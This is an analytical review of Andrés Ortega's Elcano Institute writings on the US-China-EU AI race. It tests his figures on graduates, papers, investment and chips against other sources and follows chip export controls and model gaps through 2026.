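# Andrés Ortega's Elcano analyses of the US-China-EU artificial intelligence race

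## Ortega's Elcano texts and how they measure the race

The AI race is the competition between states and their companies to lead in developing and using artificial intelligence. By most accounts the United States and China are in front, while people disagree about the standing of the third party, the European Union. Andrés Ortega Klein, a Spanish writer and analyst born in Madrid in 1954, followed this competition for the Real Instituto Elcano, an international-affairs think tank in Madrid, mostly between 2017 and 2021. He wrote for policymakers and general readers, and took his graduate totals, citation rankings and investment estimates from other people. Some of those numbers are less reliable than they look, and Ortega attributed at least one figure to the wrong country.

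### Career and texts

Ortega worked in journalism and government before turning to technology. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's biographical page, *Andrés Ortega*, he was a correspondent in London and Brussels, a columnist and an editorial writer for the newspaper El País, advised Spain's foreign minister in 1989, and twice ran the analysis department in the prime minister's office (1994–1996 and 2008–2011). His column at the institute is "Global Spectator" ("El espectador global" in Spanish). His name appears in the institute's *Global Spectator* archive as early as March 2014.

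The first relevant text is Ortega's April 2017 column, *Technology: the great Chinese game of go*. He compared Beijing's moves into one high-technology sector after another to go, a board game that players win by surrounding territory. The column was about Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that China launched in 2015, drawing inspiration from Germany's Industrie 4.0 programme. The plan called for national champions in ten sectors, including robotics, AI, self-driving cars and biomedicine. These companies had to dominate their home markets and compete abroad within a decade, and China was to cut its dependence on key foreign technology by 40% by 2020.

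Ortega's account of the methods drew on a critical report by the European Chamber of Commerce in China, which listed subsidies, limits on foreign companies' access to the market, pressure on them to hand over technology, and state-backed takeovers abroad. He added his own example of a takeover, the purchase of Kuka, Germany's largest robot maker, by Chinese investors the previous summer. He also included the reply of China's industry minister, Miao Wei, who denied that China forces anyone to transfer technology, but Ortega remarked that experience suggests otherwise. He wrongly named SoftBank, a Japanese company, among China's existing champions.

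Most of Ortega's measures of the race come from his next column, *A global Cold War over Artificial Intelligence* (Ortega, 2018), dated 20 February 2018. That June he and Mario Esteban, Elcano's Asia-Pacific specialist, published a commentary, *Perspectivas de cooperación científica y tecnológica entre España y China* (2018). Ortega also wrote a longer analysis of the same subject on his own. In June 2019 he and Félix Arteaga proposed a national plan for Spain in *Hacia un ecosistema español de Inteligencia Artificial* (2019). He published another column on the race in September 2019.

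Ortega published two working papers in 2020. *Geopolítica de la ética en Inteligencia Artificial*, from January, deals with the many competing sets of ethical principles for AI. *La carrera entre EEUU y China*, from July, is the fullest statement of his view. It combines and translates two papers he wrote in English for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where he had been a visiting fellow. CSIS published them on 13 January and 23 April 2020, so the technology figures in the Spanish text describe 2019 at the latest. Ortega followed these papers with a commentary on chips in December 2020 and the *Global Spectator* column "China, the US and the EU: three ways of confronting Big Tech" in 2021.

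Ortega's Elcano column seems to have ended with his fellowship there. *Andrés Ortega*, his author page at the online magazine The Globalist, dates the fellowship from 2014 to 2022, and his latest known Elcano piece is from February 2022. The magazine lists further articles by him up to July 2023, on topics including Ukraine, inequality and diasporas, but none on the AI race. Elcano returned to the subject with Emilio García García's *DeepSeek y Trump 2.0* (2025).

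### Graduates and internet users

Ortega wrote in the February 2018 column that China produced 1.6 million science and engineering graduates in 2017, more than any other country, though the US still attracted the best talent. But UNAM, Mexico's national university, cites a World Economic Forum count of 4.6 million recent graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in China for the same year. The two counts presumably include different degrees and fields. Both include civil engineers and chemists, so they measure how many people a country could train for AI work, not how many it has trained.

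A study from Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to count AI specialists. Axios (2018) reported that it found just under 9% of the world's AI talent in China and nearly 14% in the US, with a wider gap among the very best. That supports the second half of Ortega's sentence, about where the best people go. The scientific publisher Elsevier also found that the US was successful at attracting top researchers, but according to VentureBeat's *China could lead world in AI research in coming years*, it found a net inflow of AI researchers into China as well.

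Ortega thought China's other abundant resource was data. He called its more than 730 million internet users an unparalleled test bed and source of big data, in a market closed to some American platforms. In the CSIS papers, he also attributed this abundance to the state's power to obtain citizens' data.

The number of users is a rough guide to the value of their data. In *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, the OECD agreed that more past examples generally make predictions more accurate, but it added two conditions. The data must help to predict something that matters, and the organisation holding them does better if it can keep collecting feedback. Data from several hundred million shoppers and commuters in Chinese cities meet both conditions for a payment app or a face-recognition system. Such data matter less for the general language models that have dominated the field since late 2022,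 which are trained largely on text from the public web.

### Papers, citations and the top 100

Ortega's 2018 figures made Europe look strongest in research. Citing Financial Times calculations, he wrote that China first produced more AI articles than the EU's 28 members in 2016. In other counts, China overtook Europe later. Quartz's *Europe publishes more AI papers than the US or China* reported in December 2018 that Europe still led in data from the AI Index, a Stanford project, although Chinese output had grown 17% in 2017 and European output only 8%. The next edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, put China at 28% of the world's AI papers in 2018 and Europe at just over 27%, though the same paragraph still describes Europe as consistently the largest publisher. Each count uses its own keywords to identify AI papers, and "Europe" may mean the EU or a larger area, so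 a difference of one percentage point or two years is probably not meaningful.

Then comes a sentence that needs checking. On quality, "measured as the 5% most cited papers", the English text of the column puts the EU first, China second and the US third. Hardly anyone else ranked American research so low at the time:

- For 2011–2015, Times Higher Education's *Which countries and universities are leading on AI research?* placed the US fourth and China 34th on field-weighted citation impact, which compares a paper's citations with the average for its subject and year.
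- Elsevier found other researchers citing American papers 1.5 times as often as the field's average, as TechNode's *China's AI research has grown its global impact but lags US, Europe* (2019) reported.
- Among the 10% most cited papers of 2012 the US led with 629 and China came second, in a count by Elsevier and the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* describes.
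- In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, expected China to draw level in the top 10% only the following year, according to Dai, in *China's AI research quickly catching up to US in this new metric*.

One count that agrees with the column is the Tsinghua study, which put China first in highly cited AI papers, as China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* (2018) reported. If the Financial Times counted each region's papers in the top 5% and used a broad definition of AI, the volume of China's output could have put it ahead of the US. But Ortega offered the ranking as a measure of quality, and it is the wrong way round for the quality of a typical paper.

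The Allen Institute's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* covers only the most cited work, because a country's average can rise when it publishes fewer bad papers, even if its best papers are no better. Counts restricted to journals and conferences miss much of companies' research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University includes preprints (papers posted online before any journal accepts them) because private laboratories often publish that way. Most of the items on OpenAI's publications page were preprints when CSET looked. Leaving preprints out probably understates US research more than the EU's.

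Ortega's last research figure was that Europe had 32 of the world's top 100 AI research institutions, the US 30 and China 15. The numbers match those in *State of European Tech* (2017), an annual survey of the continent's technology sector that ranked institutions by citations of their AI papers. China Daily's *Top 10 organizations with most-quoted AI-related research papers* (2017) also gives a total of 15 for China. It used a ranking by Nikkei and Elsevier for 2012–2016, in which the Chinese Academy of Sciences came third and Tsinghua ninth. "Europe" here includes Switzerland and Turkey as well as Britain, then still an EU member. Fourteen of the 32 European institutions ranked 69th or lower. The figure shows that competent AI research was spread widely across Europe, but not that Europe led, because it counts an institution in 99th place the same as one in third.

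### Investment

The 2018 column gives little data on AI funding by country. Its European figure, €11.2 billion in 2017, covers the whole technology sector. Its AI figure, a rise from $282 million in 2011 to $2.4 billion in 2015, is a worldwide total for new companies. In the separate analysis he wrote alone, Ortega (2018) stated that China had overtaken the US in AI investment, and Esteban and Ortega, writing the same year, called China the main investor in the field.

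The Tsinghua study supported that claim. It attributed to China $27.7 billion of the $39.5 billion invested in AI companies in 2017, or 70%. The OECD's estimate for the same year was 36%. The two figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing, and later work supports the lower one. Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, which uses CSET's data, reports that Chinese investment boomed from 2015 to 2017, prompting many media claims that China was ahead, then fell sharply for two years, and that it remained below US investment throughout.

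By 2020 Ortega had dropped the claim and put the US first. The July paper quotes an EU estimate of AI investment in 2016:

| Region | Investment in AI, 2016 |
|---|---|
| United States | $15–23 billion |
| Asia (China, South Korea and Japan) | $8–12 billion |
| Europe, including the UK | $3–4 billion |

These ranges add up to $26–39 billion, the same world total that the OECD attributes to the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, so they very likely come from the same estimate. About 70% of that total was companies' internal spending on AI, and only about 20% went into start-ups. The table therefore mainly measures how much large technology companies were spending, and Europe's figure would have been low even if its start-ups had been doing well.

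The paper then turns to start-ups, where it misreports the OECD's figures. Ortega wrote that the US share of equity investment in AI start-ups went from 3% in 2015 to two-thirds "today", while Chinese companies attracted 36% in 2017 and the EU 8%. Those last three shares add up to more than 110%. In the OECD's text, China's share rose from 3% in 2015 to 36% in 2017, and two-thirds is the US share of all investment since 2011. Given the Chinese and EU shares, the US share in 2017 was at most 56%. The same sentence appears in the English original, CSIS's *The U.S.-China Race and the Fate of Transatlantic Relations*, so the error did not come from the translation.

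The correction leaves Ortega's ranking of the three powers unchanged but not his account of how they reached it. The US had led all along and China was the newcomer, whereas Ortega describes the US as coming from nowhere in two years. China's leap also depended on a small number of deals. The OECD counted about 60 Chinese deals in 2017, against some 800 American and 350 European ones, and a single deal, $3 billion for the news-recommendation company Toutiao, made up roughly half of the Chinese total implied by the OECD's percentages. In 2019, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Investment*, American companies received 64% of the disclosed equity investment in private AI companies.

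### Platforms, governments and a combined score

Ortega thought Europe's real handicap was its lack of large platforms comparable to America's Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon or China's Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. This is his least numerical measure and possibly his best. The OECD found that large technology companies made three-quarters of all AI investment in 2016, and it singled out Google and Baidu as well placed because they already had systems for collecting data and enough customers to justify the fixed costs. In his longer 2018 analysis, Ortega also counted unicorns, private technology companies worth more than $1 billion. In 2017 up to October, China produced 17 of the 46 new unicorns worldwide and the US produced 19. The count depends on investors' valuations of companies in any branch of technology, so it bears on AI only indirectly.

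Ortega thought the US, China and Europe differed fundamentally in how government and business divided the work. In the US, he wrote, private companies led, with heavy involvement from the Pentagon and its research agency DARPA. In China the state led, raising public research spending while Washington cut it and planning closely with the big platforms. Europe was mixed. Publication data partly support this. Borak reported in *Report shows China publishes most AI research papers* that Chinese government institutions produced three times as many AI journal papers as Chinese companies in 2018, and that companies had a larger share in the US. But Europe looked much like China on this measure, which suggests that it is a better guide to how much research public laboratories do than to who directs the effort.

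The 2020 paper takes its overall verdict from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that compared the three powers in August 2019 on talent, research, development, adoption, data and hardware. The US led in absolute terms, followed by China and then the EU, with China apparently improving fastest. Ortega concluded that Europe had the people and the research to compete but fell short in funding and commercial use. The comparison usefully includes hardware, which his 2018 column left out. Like any combined score, the result depends on how much weight each part gets, and measuring "in absolute terms" favours large economies over small ones that do well for their size.

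### The figures since

China publishes more AI papers than any other country. It published 273,900 in 2024, or 29% of the world total, according to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025). Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports that Chinese work drew over 40% of citation attention that year and that the country has about 30,000 active AI researchers. That number is far more relevant than the figure of 1.6 million graduates.

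Which country leads on quality still depends on the measure. Between 2017 and 2022, articles with American authors averaged 42.8 citations and those with Chinese authors 22.1, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. In the same data, China accounts for 26% of all AI articles, Europe for 18% and the US for 17%. But by 2022 China had twice as many papers as the US among the 1% most cited, as Shukla reported in *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others*. The ranking of China above the US, which looked odd in February 2018, had therefore become true by 2022, at least for the number of top papers.

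Money has gone the other way. In *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* the OECD put the world total for 2025 at $258.7 billion:

| Location of the AI firms | Venture capital received, 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | 75% |
| EU (27 members) | $15.8 billion | 6% |
| China | $13.9 billion | 5% |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | 5% |

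The 8% that Ortega quoted for the EU in 2017 included Britain, so the comparable figure is now about 11%. China's share fell strikingly, from 36% to 5%, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the OECD has since switched databases. Chinese firms received more in dollars than in 2017, but American firms received far more, much of it in a few very large deals. The five largest deals in the world account for about a quarter of the 2025 total.

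Venture capital figures also exclude what governments and listed companies themselves spend on AI. The OECD cites an experimental estimate of up to €294 billion in AI-related capital investment inside the EU in 2023, about 2.4 times global AI venture capital that year. Ortega says China's AI push comes from the state and from platforms such as Alibaba and Tencent, so the country's 5% share of venture capital may not reflect most of its AI effort.

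## Chips and export controls

An AI company can buy computing power only if someone will sell it chips. Chips, or semiconductors, do a computer's calculations, and training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of very advanced ones. In *El pulso mundial por el dominio de los semiconductores*, a December commentary that repeats parts of his July 2020 paper, Ortega (2020) called chips a "foundational technology" and placed them at the centre of the new geopolitics. He argued that China needed American chips and had no good alternative to them.

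### Why Ortega put chips at the centre

China wanted to lead in AI but couldn't make the advanced chips it runs on. In July, Ortega wrote that only 16% of the chips used in China were made there, and only half of those by Chinese companies. Attempts to produce the most sophisticated kinds had been failing for years, so China had to buy abroad. Besides the US, the only suppliers were Taiwan, South Korea and, to a lesser extent, Europe. In December he added that all of them were under American pressure, which means that an American embargo could easily become a general one.

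The remaining option was to copy foreign chips by taking them apart, but Ortega pointed out that such reverse engineering doesn't always work without the know-how. A finished chip reveals very little about how to manufacture millions of them with few defects. He also reported that China was hiring engineers from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other firms. That fits his argument, since engineers bring the missing know-how with them.

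Ortega's example of this dependence was ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. US sanctions nearly shut the company down before the Trump administration partly lifted them. The case is good evidence that Washington could halt a Chinese manufacturer's production, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A manufacturer needs new chips for every product it sells, while an AI laboratory can keep using the chips it already has.

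### The December 2020 figures

Ortega expected China to import more than $300 billion of chips in 2020, for the third year running, and noted that it spent more on them than on imported oil. He acknowledged that part of that total reflects China's role in assembling the world's electronics. He also wrote that two-thirds of the imports usually came from American plants, which looks far too high. He put China's share of world chip imports at 60%. If that is roughly its share of all chips sold, the world total was about $500 billion, and American companies' 47% share was about $235 billion. Two-thirds of China's imports would be $200 billion, so American companies would have had to sell 85% of their chips to China.

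Beijing was spending heavily to escape this position. Ortega counted $58 billion from the central government and $60 billion from local governments, plus tax breaks. But he cites James Lewis of CSIS, who says a chip factory costs almost as much as a new aircraft carrier, so $118 billion does not buy many. At least six projects worth several billion dollars each had already failed, and a semi-official Chinese report blamed the failures on poor control of local government money. Huawei, the telecoms company, was planning its own factory, which would start with simple chips for phones.

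The commentary's shares of world sales come from the research service of the US Congress, which counts sales by the nationality of the company. Ortega mentioned only in passing that American companies sometimes manufacture abroad, but this is an important qualification. *La guerra tecnológica EEUU-China y sus efectos sobre Europa* (Feás, 2023), a later Elcano analysis, divides the industry into five kinds of company, including "fabless" companies, which design complex chips but own no factories. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is fabless. TSMC makes its chips, but the sales count as American.

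Production figures look completely different. UNDEF's *Diplomacia de semiconductores*, an undated article from Argentina's defence university, covers only the most advanced chips, those of 7 nanometres or less (a smaller number means a more recent manufacturing process):

| Home of the company or factory | Share of world chip sales, 2019 (Ortega) | Share of production of the most advanced chips, undated (UNDEF) |
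|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 0% |
| South Korea | 19% | 8% |
| Japan | 10% | 0% |
| Europe | 10% | 0% |
| Taiwan | 6% | 92% |
| China | 5% | 0% |

A blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan could have stopped nearly all production of the chips that AI needs, though the first column alone makes Taiwan look like a minor supplier. Sales by nationality also understate China's role. Tricontinental, a research institute, gives China about 15% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2020, three times its share of sales. Foreign-owned factories in China probably explain part of the difference, since by Ortega's July figure Chinese companies made only half of the country's output.

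Ortega's two estimates of the American lead also look inconsistent, though they could both be right. Both texts put the US two or three generations ahead, but the July paper gives this as at least ten years and the December commentary as five to ten. China can't have gained several years in five months. However, the July figure rests on a CSIS article from October 2019. The wording also differs, since the July figure is how long China would need to close the gap and the December figure is the size of the lead. A country five years behind could well need ten to catch up, because the leader keeps advancing.

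### The controls in 2020

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods or know-how to another country, or requires a license for it. The US had controlled exports of chips and chipmaking equipment well before Donald Trump's first term, but officials decided case by case and approved nearly all applications. US exports of these products to China doubled between 2014 and 2019, according to a CSET study that Ortega cites.

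Some of these controls followed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries, including Russia, on trade in arms and in civilian technology with military uses. Its list covered more than 150 semiconductors and 20 types of equipment for making them. China and Taiwan were the only important chipmakers outside the agreement, Taiwan because of its international status. Ortega observed that Taiwan usually did what Washington asked anyway.

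Besides targeting ZTE, the Trump administration restricted sales of advanced chips and software to Huawei. In October 2019 it blacklisted eight Chinese developers of AI and face recognition, on the grounds that the authorities in Xinjiang had used their products to detain Uyghurs. Ortega left open whether this was a defence of human rights or an attempt to slow Chinese AI, since the eight were among China's most advanced AI firms. He also thought American measures had undermined Huawei's viability.

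### From October 2022 to the rule of November 2026

In October 2022 the US moved from restricting companies to restricting a technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, began to require licences for selling China any chip above a set performance level, as well as the machines for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a version of its flagship H100 with links between chips slow enough to stay within the limits. A year later BIS tightened the limits to cover the H800 too.

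US policy then changed several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and controlled the trained parameters of some AI models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In 2025 Washington also blocked sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China, then allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the US still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China.

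A ban on sales doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia. A rule to close this gap took effect on 19 November 2026 (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100 chips, which is small for an AI data centre, and operators can't avoid it by spreading the work over linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

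The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for many American-owned buyers. It tightens the checks on factories that make advanced chips for unapproved designers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters.

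The immediate background was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. US authorities are investigating the company over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a US choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but calls a middle path more likely. Congress is pushing for stricter enforcement, and one Senate bill would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

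### What China can make

Huawei, whose survival Ortega doubted, is now China's leading designer of AI chips, but it is still far behind Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 6 million, and that its best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. By these estimates, Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Huawei's flagship has half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022, so Somala and Bye put the lag at four years. They expect the lag to be about the same in 2030.

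The main obstacle is lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Export controls keep these machines out of China, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore can't pack transistors (the switches that do the calculating) as densely as TSMC can. Huawei is trying to compensate with bigger chips, systems that join 8,192 of them, and eventually circuits stacked in layers. Its AI chips won't have stacked circuits until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects its own to have them.

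This supports Ortega's point about know-how, but the machines have proved harder to replace than the chips. He concentrated on who could sell China finished chips, and mentioned equipment only briefly and ASML not at all. His estimates have held up quite well, though he was writing about chips in general and Somala and Bye compare two companies' AI chips. Four years is a little less than the five-to-ten-year lead he gave in December 2020. If Huawei is still four years behind in 2030, his July estimate that closing the gap would take at least ten years will have been correct.

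Satellite images provide a separate check on China's computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the rooftop cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips they could hold. They estimated the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of China's largest, yet it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Their conversion treats an older Huawei chip, the 910C, as worth 0.76 of an H100, which seems inconsistent with the newer flagship being worth only half. The two comparisons presumably use different kinds of calculation. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

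### DeepSeek and the gap between models

Chinese AI models are months behind American ones, though they would be years behind if performance depended only on chips. How small the gap is became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured such gaps by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On release, R1 was 130 days behind, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026) was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) was 64 days behind. The lag grows daily until the next release, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

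Cybersecurity tests show a larger gap. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang gives the American laboratories an overall lead of six to nine months. Three months is therefore probably the low end. None of the tests covers models that companies on either side have not released.

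DeepSeek's R1 shows that good engineers could do a lot with slightly restricted American chips. The company trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 limits. People often take DeepSeek as proof that chips don't matter much, but R1 doesn't show that its engineers could have done without American chips. R1 may also have mattered less in practice than its fame suggests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, go as far as to write that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the same coding tasks as the leading American products.

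Later Chinese models also benefited from American technology. In *AI*, a newsletter commentary, Parekh (2026) names smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and "distillation", which means training a model on a better model's answers. Ortega didn't account for any of these in his 2020 argument. Distillation is a particular problem for his argument because, although he was right that a chip is hard to copy from a finished example, a model's abilities are much easier to copy from its answers.

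### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Most of the evidence that export controls slowed China concerns the quantity of computing power. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies are short of computing power. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had outrun its capacity. But the controls can't account for the whole gap, because American AI companies raise far more money than Chinese ones and would very likely own more chips in a free market too. The evidence from lithography is stronger because the controls block a particular machine that China would otherwise buy and can't yet build.

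The other reading is that the controls pushed China to build its own industry. Ortega partly expected this. In July 2020 he wrote that decoupling, or cutting technological ties between the two economies, might help China towards its own goals. That December he wrote that Beijing no longer trusted Washington and would carry on whoever was US president. Huawei is the main example. Parekh cites a New York Times report that the company is now central to China's AI effort, and Cottier and Bye put its sales of the 910B and 910C at about 1.5 million chips by March 2026. Chinese customers would have had little reason to buy so many of these weaker chips if they could have freely bought Nvidia's.

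This second case is plausible but has weaker support. China was already aiming for self-sufficiency in 2015, with Made in China 2025, so American controls did not start the effort. At most they gave it urgency and guaranteed Huawei customers. Nobody knows how many chips Huawei would have made without them. The two readings are also compatible, since the controls can make China work harder on its own chips and still leave it with less computing power than it would otherwise have had. For now the loss looks larger than the gain, since Somala and Bye do not expect the four-year lag to narrow before 2030.

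It is harder to say how much the controls have held back Chinese models, because companies could get round them by renting chips until November 2026. Renting should now become more difficult, and American laboratories are also trying to stop distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine months. If it stays at three to seven months even after companies can no longer rent chips, the case that chips decide the race will look much weaker.

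### Europe's 20% target

Ortega saw Europe as a minor competitor in chips, apart from some specific strengths. He reported that the EU hoped to supply 20% of the world market within a few years. The EU's 2023 Chips Act adopted this target, with a 2030 deadline.

Europe has made little progress. It had 10% of world sales in Ortega's 2019 figures, and Marset Roca (2024), a master's thesis on the Act, reports that European industry still makes 10% of the world's chips while using 20%. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU was very unlikely to reach its target, citing a European Commission forecast of 11.7% for 2030.

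Europe would have to more than double its output to double its share, because the market is growing and other governments are paying for factories too. In *¿Debe la Unión Europea dar la batalla?*, Arnal Martínez describes a worldwide subsidy race that has spread to the EU's own members, in an industry that improves so fast that newcomers struggle to enter it. The Spanish trade union federation CCOO has reviewed the Act, with a second one in mind, in *Hacia la Ley de Chips 2.0*. The review notes that materials can cross as many as ten customs borders on the way to becoming a chip, so even with a much larger share, Europe's factories would depend on suppliers elsewhere. A larger share also might not help with AI, because it counts chips of every kind. Europe could raise its share by making more components for cars while still buying its AI chips from Nvidia.

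## Europe between the two powers

In February 2018 Ortega thought Europe was "not badly placed" in the AI race, apart from its lack of large platforms. He was gloomier by June 2019, when he and Arteaga wrote that Spain was already too late for the "first wave" of AI and should compete in applying the next one to industry. In *La carrera entre EEUU y China y el futuro de las relaciones* (2020), Ortega wrote that Europe as a whole had lost the first wave. He reported a general opinion that it was well behind even in the second generation and should concentrate on later ones.

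European research hadn't collapsed in those two years, but Ortega seems to have begun giving more weight to funding and commercial use than to published papers.

### Why Europe fell behind

In 2020 Ortega blamed Europe's lag on an incomplete digital single market, too little public and private investment in high technology, and too many companies in some sectors. His example was telecoms, where strong competition leaves operators with thin margins and less to invest. The incomplete single market particularly hurts young companies. A start-up that succeeds in Spain may face different rules in Germany, while an American competitor has a continent-wide market from the start.

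Ortega (2024), in *The EU regulates, the US rules*, written after he had left Elcano, gave a longer list of European weaknesses. He wrote that Europe trains too few scientists and loses many of them to the US, has no real venture capital market, and lacks companies of continental size. He also argued that Pentagon money originally drove the development of the internet, whereas European countries run separate defence industries and have no equivalent of DARPA.

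Hafied (2025), in *EU can be relevant in AI through frugal development*, names many of the same causes and adds that the EU's 24 official languages leave less text in each language for training a model. This can't be the deciding factor, because Hafied also credits Chinese developers with covering Urdu, Bengali and Swahili.

The advice to skip a generation was weaker than the diagnosis, because the next generation turned out to be general language models, which need even more capital and computing power than earlier AI systems. Europe still had the shortages that had held it back before. According to Hafied, its most promising start-ups, such as the French company Mistral AI, depend on American cloud services.

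### Technological sovereignty

Ortega feared that Europeans would end up choosing between American and Chinese systems without controlling either. The alternative is usually called technological sovereignty, the ability of a state or the EU to make its own technology choices without depending on foreign suppliers. Ortega preferred a looser definition. In "The view from Spain", an essay for *Europe’s digital sovereignty*, by Álvarez-Pallete López, Giddens and colleagues, he defined "digital sovereignty" as Europeans' control of their digital environment even when they depend heavily on others, and called it "always a relative concept". By this definition, Europe can become more sovereign while still buying American software.

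Ortega reported that European companies complained of a "neocolonial" dependence on the big American and Chinese technology firms. He thought Europe might be able to choose between the two countries economically but not politically, because Chinese values and behaviour in technology were too far from Western ones. He therefore expected Europe to depend mostly on the US.

Open-weight models have since made the choice a little less stark. A European company can now run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending data to China, although it still needs the servers and the chips inside them.

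Ortega also asked whom "European" sovereignty would include. France and Germany had agreed on a joint virtual centre for AI research and had started GAIA-X, a European cloud project. He welcomed both but objected that Europe's future champions could not all be Franco-German. Spain spent 1.24% of its GDP on research and development in 2018, compared with an EU average of 2%. If it were outside such projects, it would replace one dependence with another.

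Ortega's ambitious measure of success was to have at least two European companies among the world's ten largest technology firms before the European Commission's term ended in 2024. In June of that year, he was still complaining that Europe had no champions to rival the American and Chinese giants.

Ortega also doubted that the money was sufficient, and the EU's own funding was smaller than he wrote. In the essay, he describes €20 billion a year as the Commission's budget for European AI and notes that Google's parent company alone spent more on research. But in the 2019 plan, he and Arteaga had correctly described the €20 billion as a target for all public and private investment in the EU. The EU itself was to contribute at least €7 billion over seven years, or about €1 billion a year.

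### Three ways of handling data

Ortega thought the contest between the powers was also a contest between three ways of controlling data:

- In the US, companies such as Google, Amazon and Facebook collect huge amounts of data about their users and make money from it.
- In the EU, the rights of citizens and consumers come first, possibly at the expense of companies' competitiveness.
- In China, the state sponsors the technology and has the power to obtain citizens' data.

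Ortega used medical records as an example of Europe's disadvantage in data for AI. He wrote that China could combine its records on a national scale and the US could come fairly close. Europe had a large population but kept its data divided and gave priority to privacy, so it got little benefit from its size.

The scheme is useful, but it defines the American and Chinese models by who holds the data and the European one by what the law allows the holder to do. American companies owned the great majority of cloud services and data centres even in Europe, as Ortega acknowledged, so a European's data could fall under both the European and American models. American and Chinese surveillance also differ more in purpose than in quantity. London had almost as many cameras as Beijing, but Ortega argued that China used AI for political control and the West mainly for commerce.

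By 2021, Ortega was describing all three governments as trying to regain control of the big platforms. In his Elcano column *China, the US and the EU*, he explained that after years of laxness, Beijing had blocked the stock-market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial arm, and begun investigating Alibaba. American authorities were suing Google and Facebook under existing competition law. The EU wanted new laws, with the Digital Services Act covering platforms' liability for content and the Digital Markets Act covering companies that others can't avoid using.

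This makes the Chinese model look less settled than it had in 2020, since the state had presumably lost some of the control it must "regain". Washington might go easy on its platforms because, as Ortega noted in the column, they invest heavily in AI and other technologies in which the US competes with China, so breaking them up could hurt the US geopolitically.

### Rules as a form of power

Ortega wrote in 2020 that "regulation is power". When a country's rules become the international standard, the cost of adapting falls on foreign companies rather than its own. He argued that China had understood this. Its companies were helping to shape United Nations standards for face recognition, and Beijing was using Belt and Road investments to win favourable policies in developing countries.

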